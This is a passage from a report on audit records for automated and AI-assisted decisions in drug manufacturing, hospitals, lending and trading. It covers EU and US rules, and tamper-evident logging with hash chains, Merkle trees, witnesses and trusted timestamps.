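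The draft would also have firms record what influenced the model. For the vials, the system would record which features of each test image contributed to a rejection, perhaps using a heat map or SHAP, a method that estimates each feature's contribution to a result. Someone would then review whether those features were relevant, since a model that reacts to reflections instead of glass could still score well in a test. The system would also log the model's confidence in each classification where applicable, and the firm would consider having the model return "undecided" when confidence was very low.

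Both recording duties apply when the firm tests the model. The draft does not require equivalent records for each decision on the production line, so an inspector investigating a contaminated batch might find heat maps for thousands of test images but none for the contaminated vials.

Once a model is in use, the draft requires the firm to document any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and to justify any decision not to retest. The firm must also be able to detect unauthorised changes, and it must monitor performance and inputs. If it has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must keep records of that person's review. For test data, an audit trail would log access and changes, and the firm would record how many times it had used the data, because developers who test repeatedly on the same images can tune the model to those images.

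The draft's contentious provision is that firms should not use large language models, or any other model whose output can vary for the same input, in critical applications. At a February 2026 meeting, drug industry representatives asked for a risk-based route to using these models in critical manufacturing, according to notes published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* identifies opposition to banning specific technologies as one of the main themes of the consultation. EMA began to reassess the exclusion and held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather expert views on possible safeguards, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

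Drapeau argues that several of the draft's controls would be hard to apply to a language model. A drug maker can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. The model can generate an explanation of its answer, but that explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. And a vendor that hosts the model can change it without the drug maker noticing. The factory's audit trail could then show the same model name before and after the change.

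As of 11 August 2026, Annex 22 was not final, and the published draft still contained the exclusion. Under their work plan, the inspectors are due to send a final text to the Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026, and the Commission would then have to adopt it.

### Who opened the patient's file

The best-known logging requirement for US hospitals comes from HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law. Its Security Rule applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. These organizations must have mechanisms to record and examine activity in any system that holds electronic patient information, and they must review those records regularly. The rule doesn't list which events to log. It requires organizations to keep certain compliance documents for six years, but it is unclear whether these include raw access logs.

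These audit controls exist to protect privacy. They can expose a clerk who looks up a celebrity's test results, which section 11.10(e) does not cover because the clerk changed nothing. They are much less useful for investigating a missed case of sepsis. An access log might show that a nurse opened the patient's chart at 15:04, but not how she interpreted the alert or why she dismissed it.

The federal certification programme for health-record software, run by a health department office known as ONC, goes further. It is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Certified software must log actions on health information, prevent its own functions from changing or deleting the log, and be able to detect whether anyone has altered it. The financial rules don't expressly require this ability to detect tampering. A separate criterion requires software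 to use hashes to check that health information hasn't changed in transit between systems.

The protection is limited because the vendor chooses the detection method and no outside witness has to hold a copy. These requirements survived a recent round of deregulation. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. According to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, the final rule of October 2026 removed 14 and kept every privacy and security requirement.

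Separate rules cover the patient's medical record. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must keep it for at least five years. It must include orders, nursing notes, medication records, laboratory reports and vital signs, and the person responsible for each entry must date, time and authenticate it. The rules don't mention scores from predictive software.

### Medical devices that change

Software that advises clinicians can be a medical device subject to FDA regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) gives the example of software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician. The agency reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the recommendation. Urgency can change the status of otherwise similar software. The FDA may not enforce its rules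 against a program that uses blood pressure, smoking history and similar data to predict future heart problems, but a program that predicts a heart problem within 24 hours is a device that the agency intends to oversee.

Software stays outside the device rules only if it lets the clinician review the basis for its advice. The FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also alert the clinician when a particular patient's data is missing or corrupted. The guidance isn't binding and doesn't name products, so it doesn't settle whether Epic's model is a device. On a plain reading of the sepsis example, though, the model looks like one.

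A medical device maker must keep its quality records, including those on design changes and complaints, for the device's expected lifetime or two years, whichever is longer. It ordinarily needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A model that needs regular retraining could therefore require repeated reviews, so in December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to get changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

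FDA guidance recommends that a plan for an AI device have three parts: the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer might plan to retrain a sepsis model every year on recent patient data, and to release an update only if it catches at least as many cases as the old version without raising more false alerts. If an update passes, the manufacturer could release it without going back to the FDA. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

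In practice, this requires the manufacturer to track versions. To show that it has stayed within the plan, the manufacturer needs to know each version's contents, its training data and the tests it passed. The plan should also specify whether updates will be the same everywhere or adapted to each site, which matters for a model that the University of Michigan and Emory have tuned differently.

But a plan is optional, and the resulting files belong to the manufacturer. They would not show which version was running when a particular patient deteriorated, unless the hospital or the manufacturer also recorded when it was installed there. In Europe, the AI Act would require automatic logging for AI in medical devices, but only from August 2028.

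### What vendors must disclose

ONC's certification programme also regulates what vendors disclose about predictive tools, though it will soon stop doing so. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers such a tool has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among them the tool's developer and funding, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

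The October 2026 rule removes both requirements, effective 28 December. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The health department expects the whole deregulatory package to save $1.55 billion.

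Most of the public comments opposed this change. Some pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety, rather than clinicians at the bedside. This objection is persuasive. The attributes described a model in general, so an investigator won't lose the record of any individual alert. But she may lose evidence of what the vendor promised, such as that the model was intended only for adults, unless the hospital's contract required that information.

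ONC's reliance on the FDA is also better justified for some tools than for others. If a sepsis alert counts as a device, the FDA can demand evidence about it. Many other decision-support tools are not subject to device review, and according to Nonalgorithmic, the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum standard left for them.

Hospitals can keep their own records of how people respond to a tool. A Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance shows why these records are worth having. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to Nonalgorithmic's report on records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not, which a log of only the final decisions would not show.

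### Following one sepsis alert

Suppose a US hospital sets its threshold at 30, and a patient's score of 34 triggers an alert at 15:00. A nurse opens the chart at 15:04 and dismisses the alert, and at 16:20 a doctor orders antibiotics. Part 11 and the European manufacturing rules don't apply to ordinary hospital care, so the other regimes determine which records are required.

| Item | Federal rule that requires a record | What may be missing |
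|---|---|---|
| Blood results and vital signs | Medicare hospital rules | Which values had reached the model by 15:00 |
| Score of 34 | None expressly | The score itself |
| Model version | Device rules, if the model is a device | Which version was running at this hospital |
| Threshold of 30 and local tuning | None expressly, though a change control plan may cover the tuning | Who chose the settings, and when |
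| Opening of the chart | HIPAA and software certification | Whether the nurse read the alert |
| Dismissal of the alert | None expressly | The nurse's reason |
| Antibiotic order | Medicare hospital rules | Whether the alert prompted it |

The rules cover the patient's treatment far better than the software's part in it. Hospitals store at least some of the missing data, since Wong and colleagues could count the scores patients received at Michigan. But no federal rule sets a retention period specifically for sepsis scores, and a hospital might delete them after a few months to save space. A hospital that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, but a family may not learn of an alert until long after the hospital has deleted the scores.

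## Can a record be altered without anyone noticing?

Even when a rule forbids changes to a record, an auditor needs a way to tell later whether anyone made one. Most tamper-evident logs start with a hash chain, which catches careless edits. The more of the system a suspected editor controls, the more safeguards the operator needs beyond the chain.

### A chain of three loans

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each record covers that record and the hash before it:

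`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || record_i)`

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

Suppose the refused mortgage, record 88,213, comes between two approvals. A year later the applicant alleges discrimination, and someone at the bank lowers her recorded credit score from 641 to 601 to make the refusal easier to justify. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

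| Record | Contents | Hash stored at the time | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88,212 | Score 702, approved | 4be1 | 4be1 |
| 88,213 | Score 641, now 601, refused | 9c07 | d35a |
| 88,214 | Score 688, approved | 17f2 | a846 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds that the hash for record 88,212 still matches, but the hashes for 88,213 and 88,214 don't. Record 88,214 fails even though nobody changed it, because its hash depends on the hash of the record before it.

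The editor might try to hide the edit by replacing 9c07 with d35a. The refusal would then match its own hash, but the bank's software had computed the next hash, 17f2, from 9c07, so that hash would still fail the check. To hide the edit, the editor would have to replace every hash from the altered record to the end of the log.

Anyone who can write to the whole log can alter a record and recompute the hashes, because computing a hash requires no secret. Even a long log takes little time to rehash. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) reports hashing 100,000 records into a tree and signing the result in 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro. A database administrator could quickly rebuild a bank's hash chain after changing a record, and the new chain would pass every check.

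Signing each record prevents an administrator without the signing key from altering it unnoticed, but the bank holds the key and could change a record and sign it again. A plain hash chain would seem to satisfy the US certification rule for health-record software, although a hospital administrator with full access could rebuild the chain to hide a change.

The edit would be discovered if someone outside the bank had written down the hash 17f2. That hash depends on all three records, so a single hash kept out of the editor's reach is enough to detect a change to any record before it.

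### Destroying old keys

An intruder who breaks into the logging server is easier to defend against than the operator. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a defence in the late 1990s that newer systems still build on. The logging server and a separate, trusted machine begin with the same secret key. For each new record, the server then does four things:

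1. It adds the record to the hash chain.
2. It computes a tag from the latest chain hash and the current key. This tag, called a message authentication code, works like a signature, except that the same key both makes and checks it.
3. It hashes the current key to produce the next one.
4. It erases the current key.

An intruder who takes over the server just after record 88,214 finds only the key for record 88,215. To forge a tag for the refusal, the intruder would need the key for record 88,213, and nobody can run the hash function backwards to recover it. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. The original scheme also encrypts each record with a key derived the same way, which keeps the intruder from reading earlier entries.

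The protection covers only records made before the break-in. After that, the intruder can make the server write and tag any record. The intruder can also delete old records, and Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent this. The trusted machine will detect the gap only when the server next reports to it.

They also acknowledge that none of this is necessary if the server has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it can send each record there at once. Most banks and hospitals now have such connections. For them, the scheme is mainly useful for the short time before a record leaves the server, or for devices that are often offline.

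This scheme doesn't protect against an operator that runs both machines, since anyone with the starting key can derive all the other keys and rewrite the log from the beginning. The bank could have its regulator run the trusted machine instead. But then the regulator could forge entries too, and in a dispute a valid tag wouldn't show whether the bank or the regulator had made it.

### Nitro

Tagging every event as it happens can slow a busy server and cause it to lose log entries. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a system called Nitro to reduce both problems. It records system calls, which are requests programs make to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. Nitro runs inside the core of Linux, which the operator doesn't have to modify.

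Like Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, Nitro replaces its key after every entry. It combines the tags into one running tag and periodically saves an encrypted copy alongside the log. It encrypts the copies because an earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its tags unencrypted, which let an intruder delete the most recent entries and put back an older tag that matched the remaining ones. The saved copies also help an auditor determine how much of a damaged log is intact, whereas a single tag for the whole log shows only that something has changed.

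Nitro gets much of its speed from giving each processor core its own key and tag, so cores don't have to wait for one another. On the 36-core test machine, this required about 1.2 kilobytes of secret data in memory, which gives an attacker less to steal than the 3.2 megabytes required by KennyLoggings.

Zhao and colleagues report performance 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests, and 2 to 10 times better in realistic workloads such as web browsing. In seven stress tests, the systems lost these shares of their log data:

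| System | Tamper-evident? | Data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 5% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2% |

The two eAudit rows are the most useful for an operator choosing a system. eAudit is a fast logger with no tamper protection, and adding Nitro's cryptography to it without redesigning the rest made it lose far more data. A bank that adds hashing to an existing logger could end up with a log that is harder to alter but less complete. However, the tests used deliberately extreme loads that a mortgage system would rarely approach.

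For the sepsis alert, Nitro might show that a program wrote to the hospital's database at 15:00, but not that the score was 34, so the hospital would still need the decision record. Nitro could help catch an administrator who edited the database later, because the edit would produce its own system calls. This works only if the auditor who holds Nitro's starting secret is independent of the administrator.

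### Merkle trees

A hash chain is also cumbersome to check. To show that the refusal is in the log, the bank must supply every link between that record and a hash the auditor already trusts. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that this might take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events. Their design, based on a Merkle tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

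For a log of eight loans, the software hashes each record, which gives L1 to L8. It then hashes these in pairs, and keeps pairing the results until one value remains:

- `P12 = H(L1 || L2)`, and likewise P34, P56 and P78
- `Q1-4 = H(P12 || P34)` and `Q5-8 = H(P56 || P78)`
- `T8 = H(Q1-4 || Q5-8)`

The top hash, T8, depends on all eight records. The bank signs T8 together with the size of the log, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint.

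An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. Suppose the refusal is record 3 and the applicant's lawyer has the checkpoint. The bank gives the lawyer the record and three hashes: L4, P12 and Q5-8. The lawyer's software hashes the record to get L3, combines it with L4 to get P34, combines that with P12 to get Q1-4, and combines that with Q5-8. If the result is T8, the record is in the log exactly as shown. A score of 601 instead of 641 would give a different result. The three hashes are all the lawyer receives about the other seven borrowers.

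The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty levels can hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, records, so the proof for one loan among a million contains about 20 hashes, and the proof for one among two million contains about 21. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the bank has only added to the log since an earlier checkpoint. If the lawyer kept a checkpoint from when the log had four records, the lawyer already has that log's top hash, Q1-4. The bank now supplies Q5-8, and the lawyer checks that the two hashes combine to give T8. If the bank had altered record 3 since the checkpoint, Q1-4 would no longer be part of the new tree, and the bank could not supply a hash that combines with it to give T8.

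Most logs don't have such convenient sizes. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), by the programmer Russ Cox, works through an example in which a log grows from 7 records to 13 and the proof takes six hashes. The number of hashes still grows very slowly as the log gets longer.

The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, which protects web browsing. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and a fraudulent certificate lets a criminal impersonate a bank. Certificate issuers therefore enter certificates in public Merkle-tree logs, where anyone can look for ones that shouldn't exist. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* sets out the format for checkpoints and both kinds of proof. It is an experimental specification from December 2021 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

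Loan files and patient records can't be public, so far fewer people would check them. This is a serious drawback because, as Crosby and Wallach stress, a log nobody audits isn't tamper-evident. An operator that knows nobody will check a certain record can change it without being caught. Their design assumes that at least one auditor is honest. It also requires whoever submits a record to pass the resulting checkpoint to the auditors immediately, before the operator can persuade the submitter to help cover up a change. A bank could partly meet this requirement by printing the checkpoint on the refusal letter.

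### Two versions of the same log

Even with regular audits, an operator can keep two versions of a log and show them to different people, which is called a split view. For example, a bank might show its supervisor a log in which an applicant's score was 601, and show the applicant's lawyer one in which it was 641. Both logs have valid signatures, and entries are only ever added to each, so the bank can give the supervisor and the lawyer correct inclusion and consistency proofs for as long as it maintains both versions.

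The attack fails if the supervisor and the lawyer compare checkpoints. Two checkpoints for the same log with the same size but different top hashes prove that the bank signed two histories. If the sizes differ, they can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the bank won't be able to produce. Cox notes that an operator's only excuse would then be that somebody else had taken over its system. He adds that the operator has to keep up the lie forever, because each reader expects every later log to include everything in the earlier one.

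Some papers use terms that wrongly suggest they have solved the split-view problem, in which a bank shows different logs to different people. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) offers a proof of "non-equivocation" for a hash chain, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different sequences of records that end in the same hash. This doesn't prevent a split view, because the bank's two logs end in different hashes.

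A supervisor and an applicant's lawyer may never speak to each other, so it is safer to have a witness compare checkpoints. The witness stores the latest checkpoint it has accepted for each log. When the bank sends a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof from the old checkpoint and signs the new one only if the proof is correct. Auditors reject any checkpoint signed by too few witnesses.

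Requiring more signatures makes it harder for the bank to maintain two versions. Suppose there are three witnesses and auditors require two signatures. Two versions need four signatures in total, so at least one witness must sign both, which an honest witness won't do. If auditors require only one signature, the bank can send each version to a different witness, and all three can be honest without noticing anything. In general, if there are n witnesses and auditors require m signatures, at least 2m − n witnesses have to cheat. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three have to cheat. This assumes that all auditors use the same list of witnesses. If the supervisor and the lawyer use entirely separate lists, the bank can again show the witnesses on each list a different version.

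A witness receives the size of the log and a hash, but no customer data. An accounting firm, a regulator or even a rival bank could therefore serve as the witness, though a rival would learn how many decisions the bank was making. Schneier and Kelsey suggested a related arrangement, in which logging machines periodically record one another's latest hashes in their own logs. Two hospitals could easily do this, and neither could then rewrite its older records without contradicting the other's log.

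A witness can show that a record has changed but not what it originally contained, whereas the Consolidated Audit Trail holds copies of the share orders themselves.

### Whom each kind of storage requires you to trust

Vendors sell several kinds of storage as "immutable". They differ mainly in who would have to be dishonest for an alteration to go unnoticed.

| Storage | Protection | Whom the auditor must trust |
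|---|---|---|
| WORM | The device or service refuses to overwrite a record during its retention period | The storage supplier, and anyone with physical access to the disks |
| Ledger database | The database keeps a hashed history of every change | The operator or its cloud company, unless someone outside keeps the hashes |
| Permissioned blockchain | Several organisations hold copies and must agree on each addition | Enough of the member organisations not to collude |
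| Public blockchain | Computers around the world hold copies and follow common rules for adding to them | That no group controls most of the computing power or money behind the system |
| Merkle tree with witnesses | Witnesses refuse to sign a rewritten history | Enough of the witnesses not to collude |

WORM storage is the only one of these designed to stop the operator from destroying its own copy, so it is valuable even to a firm that uses hashes. But many products enforce the restriction with software on ordinary disks, and an insider with full privileges and access to the hardware may be able to bypass it. WORM storage also doesn't show that an auditor has the original disk. A bank could copy its records to a new WORM disk with one score changed and present that disk instead, although an outside checkpoint would expose the swap.

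A ledger database is convenient because developers can use it much like any other database. But if the bank runs it, the bank can rebuild it, just as it could rebuild the three-loan chain.

The members of a permissioned blockchain might be ten banks, or a group of hospitals and their insurer. The system offers little protection if one firm runs all the computers, as can happen in pilot projects. It is also fairly slow and storage-intensive. Benchmarks collected by Solozobov include a blockchain logging system that handled 3,000 to 3,500 entries a second and stored about 800 bytes for each, with every member keeping the full history. Another logger in the collection used a protected area of an Intel processor and recorded more than a million events a second. That approach requires trust in Intel, and the processor had only 128 megabytes of protected memory.

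A public blockchain avoids the need to choose members. An operator would normally publish only its top hash there, since the records are confidential and space is expensive. According to Kao, publishing one hash per batch of routine decisions, instead of one per decision, cuts the cost by a factor of 10 to 100. Auditors still have to know where on the blockchain to look, because a bank could publish hashes for two different logs and direct different auditors to each.

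The choice between witnesses and blockchains is partly political. Digital Bazaar, a software company that has drafted a specification for cryptographic event logs, objects that central witnesses gain power over everyone who depends on them. It also lists complaints that some blockchains use a lot of energy, that others concentrate influence among those with the most capital, and that some governments are wary of the cryptocurrencies involved. For a bank or hospital that already answers to a regulator, a few named witnesses seem more practical, because the operator knows whom to call when something breaks and a court can summon them.

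### What the protection costs

The length of an entry in an ordinary log can reveal what it is about. In a hospital log, a very large entry probably contains a scan or a long clinical note, even if it is encrypted. Kao's design addresses this by reducing every event to the same number of hashes, usually 8 to 12, plus a signature. One hash might cover the inputs, another the output and a third the model version. Twelve 32-byte hashes take up 384 bytes, whether the event is a single blood pressure reading or a full set of images.

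In tests on artificial data, a prototype produced about 35,000 of these items a second on one processor thread and 280,000 on 16 cores. Kao's company has applied for patents on parts of the design.

The operator must keep the original records alongside the hashes. The security proof also assumes that any two different events differ in at least one of the hashed fields. If a hospital forgot to hash the alert threshold, someone could change it from 30 to 40 in the stored record and the hashes would still match.

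Beshane measured how much a prototype slows down when it ensures that records survive a crash. The prototype gives whoever requested a decision a signed receipt that shows whether the record has reached permanent storage. Without waiting for the disk, it issued about 27,000 receipts a second with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds; waiting reduced this to about 240 a second and raised the delay to 16 milliseconds. Beshane had claimed better results for an earlier version, then found that the released prototype didn't reproduce them and rebuilt it.

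Even the slow setting, which waits for the disk, is fast enough for both of this report's examples. The loan decision took 840 milliseconds, and waiting would add about 2%. A hospital that scores 500 patients every 15 minutes produces roughly one score every two seconds. Speed is a real constraint for card payments and share trading, but it isn't a plausible reason for a lender or hospital to leave its decision log unprotected.

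Having an outside party hold the checkpoints takes more effort, and many prototypes leave this out. Beshane's prototype groups records into signed Merkle trees, each linked to the one before, but has no outside witness. The paper acknowledges that the holder of the signing key could therefore maintain two versions of the log, or restore an old copy of all of it and continue from there. Receipts kept by customers would expose some of these changes.

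### Draft standards

Operators have few finished standard formats to choose from. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and the IETF hasn't endorsed it. The March 2026 version expired on 29 September.

The draft rightly requires one standard way of writing out each record before hashing it, a detail that is easy to overlook. The same data can be written in more than one way, for example with the income before the credit score or after it, and each version has a different hash. Without this requirement, an auditor's software might report tampering when another program had merely reordered the fields.

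The draft protects much less against the operator. Each session (one continuous run of the agent) has its own SHA-256 chain, but signatures are optional and there are no witnesses. Under the draft, operators "should" store a summary hash of each session in a separate, append-only system, but in IETF usage "should" marks a recommendation. An operator could therefore follow every mandatory rule and still be able to rewrite any session. The final record of a session is especially exposed because each record's hash is stored in the next record, and the final record has no next record. Unless the operator signs it, anyone with access can change it without breaking the chain.

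The draft also makes an exception for deleted records. If a customer has a legal right to have her data erased, the operator replaces the record with a marker that gives the reason and the original hash. The marker doesn't match the next link in the chain, so the draft allows checking software to accept the break. But the chain doesn't protect the reason, so an employee could remove an embarrassing decision and label the deletion a privacy request, and the log would still pass the check.

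Mih (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, takes a different approach. The operator still runs its own log, but it signs checkpoints and sends them to witnesses, which the draft defines as parties other than the operator. The witnesses check each checkpoint against earlier ones and either keep it or countersign it. This would be the better starting point for a bank or hospital, although it too is only a draft.

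### The guarantee, stated exactly

Suppose the bank's log is a Merkle tree, and enough witnesses have signed a checkpoint that covers the refusal. If someone later changes the applicant's score, the bank can't produce an inclusion proof that links the altered record to that checkpoint. Nor can it produce a consistency proof from that checkpoint to a log in which the altered record has taken the original's place. An auditor who asks for these proofs will detect the change, as long as four assumptions hold:

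- The hash function and the signatures are still secure, which may not be true of a record kept for decades.
- Too few witnesses are dishonest for the bank to get two versions signed.
- The auditor got the list of witnesses and their public keys from someone other than the bank.
- Someone kept the signed checkpoint and actually checks the record against it.

The guarantee starts only when the bank sends a checkpoint to its witnesses. The bank refused the application at 14:07:31, so if it sends checkpoints every hour on the hour, it has more than 52 minutes to change the score without leaving a trace in the log. After 15:00 it can still delete the record. The auditor would know that a record was missing but couldn't recover the score from the hash.

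## Can the log prove when a decision was made?

If a witness signed the bank's checkpoint at 15:00, the refusal was in the log by 15:00. That doesn't prove that the bank refused the application at 14:07:31, because that time comes from the bank's own clock. Three moments can matter in a dispute:

- *Decision time* is when the software reached its result.
- *Writing time* is when the log stored the record. This usually follows within a second, but if a network fails, a hospital might not store a 15:00 sepsis score until 15:40.
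- *Outside time* is when someone independent of the operator first received the record or its hash.

The operator can misstate the first two, but not the third.

### How to backdate a record

A timestamp written by the operator shows only what the operator's clock read or what someone typed into the field. Suppose a bank requires a loan officer to review every refusal the same day, but nobody reviewed one made on 12 March. After a complaint on 20 March, an administrator sets the server's clock back to 12 March and the officer enters a review. The hash and signature will be valid, because they cover whatever time the record contains.

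In a hash chain, an entry backdated to 12 March would look suspicious if it came after entries dated 20 March. An administrator could instead insert it among the 12 March entries and rebuild the chain from there, but a witness's checkpoints from that day would reveal the change. With hourly checkpoints, a record that first appears between 14:00 and 15:00 can't credibly be dated 11:00.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, point out that routine stamping also protects documents before a company knows which ones are incriminating. By the time it finds out, it is too late to change them. This works well for loan records, since complaints usually arrive weeks or months later, but less well for sepsis records. A patient can deteriorate within an hour, so hospital staff may know which record is embarrassing before the next hourly checkpoint. A hospital therefore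 has more reason than a lender to send checkpoints every minute or so.

### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta wanted a digital equivalent of the bound laboratory notebook, whose numbered pages make it hard to slip in an entry later, and they wanted it to work even if the timestamping company was dishonest. In their scheme, clients send the company hashes of their documents, and the company returns signed, numbered certificates. Each certificate contains the time, the client's number, the document's hash, the same details from the previous certificate, and a hash that ties it to the certificates before that. The company then tells each client who made the next request.

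Suppose the bank's request is number 501 and an engineering firm's is number 502. The applicant's lawyer can ask the engineering firm for its certificate, which should contain the bank's hash, and can then check number 503 in the same way. If the bank and the timestamping company later conspire to backdate a different record, the certificate the engineering firm already holds won't contain that record's hash. They can't prepare a certificate for a future date either, because it would have to include requests that the company hasn't received yet. They could still invent a series of false clients long enough that the lawyer gives up checking.

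The scheme relies on clients to keep their certificates, so a second version links each certificate to several neighbours. Haber and Stornetta also proposed a version without the company, in which the document's hash selects, in effect at random, the other clients who must sign and date it. If half the clients were dishonest and this version required 40 signatures, a forger would have to try about 2^40 (roughly a trillion) versions of the document before the hash selected only dishonest clients.

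Bayer, Haber and Stornetta combined many time-stamping requests into a Merkle tree and suggested publishing its top hash in a newspaper advertisement (*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, 1992). Libraries would keep the newspaper on microfilm, and no bank could alter every copy. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020), which includes 2018 photographs of the then-current hash in the New York Times.

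### Trusted timestamps

It is simpler to trust one timestamping authority. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out a standard way to do this, usually called RFC 3161:

1. The bank sends the authority a hash of the record, preferably with a large random number.
2. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs the result and returns it. This signed statement is called a token.
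3. The bank checks the signature, the hash and the random number, which shows that the reply isn't an old one, and stores the token with the record.

An auditor needs to check who runs the timestamping authority, because the standard allows an organisation to run its own for internal use. A token from the bank's own server is little better evidence of the time than the bank's clock.

Anyone who steals the authority's signing key can issue tokens with any date. All the tokens signed with that key then become suspect, including the genuine ones. An audit trail of every token the authority has issued, or a second token from a different authority, may help to separate genuine tokens from false ones.

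Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, courts presume that a "qualified" electronic timestamp shows the correct date and time, and that nobody has changed the data since. Only providers with qualified status, supervised by a national authority, can issue one. In a dispute, the applicant would have to show that the bank's timestamp was wrong. The presumption doesn't cover when the bank made the decision, or whether the record was true when the bank submitted it.

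### The earliest possible time

A timestamp or a published hash proves that data existed before a certain moment, but the data could be much older. The bank could write a record in January and have it stamped in March. Bayer and colleagues explain that to prove a record was made after a certain moment, the record must contain something that nobody could have predicted before then. In the same way, a photograph of a person holding today's newspaper shows that it was taken no earlier than today.

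For example, the bank's software could include in each record the latest value from a public source of random numbers. If the record contains a value published at 14:07 and an outside authority stamps it at 14:08, someone completed the record within that minute. Some ordinary inputs also set an earliest possible time. If the credit bureau puts a random reference number on its report of 3 March, a record containing that number can't be older than the report.

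These limits apply to the record, not the decision. Suppose a hospital holds its sepsis records in a queue before logging them, and at 16:15 staff discover that they missed an alert from 15:00. They replace the queued record with one that puts the alert at 16:15, include a fresh random value and have it stamped immediately. The false record will pass every check. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge that if any time can pass between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against backdating.

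They suggest making the stamp part of the event. In their example, a telephone switch can't process the next call without linking information from the previous one. The hospital's software could likewise wait for a token before displaying an alert. A one-second delay would hardly matter for a score that updates every 15 minutes. If the timestamping service failed, though, the software should display the alert anyway and mark the record as unstamped, because a late alert could harm the patient. The hospital also controls this software, so an auditor would have to confirm that nobody could bypass the step.

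### Clocks that reverse events

Share trading is too fast for an outside party to timestamp every event, so regulators limit how far firms' clocks may differ from official time. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation … supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) contains the EU's current rule. Its clock provisions have applied since 2 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*. They cover trading venues, their members and now firms that publish or consolidate trade data.

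The required accuracy depends on the type of trading and the speed of the systems. The Commission notes that a venue may receive several thousand orders a second. At 5,000 a second, the average gap between orders is 200 microseconds (millionths of a second). Voice trading can have a looser standard, because people agree the trade some time before anyone records it. Venues and their members must also be able to identify the exact point in their systems where they apply the timestamp, and show that this point stays the same. An order gets an earlier timestamp if it is stamped on reaching the network card than if it is stamped when the trading software reads it.

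*Time-stamping and business clocks synchronisation under MiFID II* describes two main limits on clock error, 100 microseconds and one millisecond, in the regulation that applied until March 2026. High-frequency trading firms had to meet the 100-microsecond limit. A trading venue's limit depended on how quickly its system handled messages, and A-Team Insight gives a limit of one millisecond for venues whose systems took longer than a millisecond.

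The United States has been much less strict with brokers. The SEC's 2016 plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail allowed their clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds, or one second for events handled manually. Exchanges had to keep their clocks accurate to within 100 microseconds.

Clock errors within the US limit of 50 milliseconds can reverse the order of events in a log. Suppose a broker receives customers' orders on a server whose clock is 40 milliseconds fast, and trades for itself on another whose clock is 40 milliseconds slow. Both clocks meet the limit, but if the broker trades less than 80 milliseconds after receiving an order, the log will show the trade first.

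| Event | True time | Clock error | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's order arrives | 10:00:00.000 | +40 ms | 10:00:00.040 |
| Broker places its own order | 10:00:00.060 | −40 ms | 10:00:00.020 |

The broker traded after it received the customer's order, and may have exploited it. Although nobody has falsified anything, the records show the trade happening first, which would mean the broker couldn't have known about the order.

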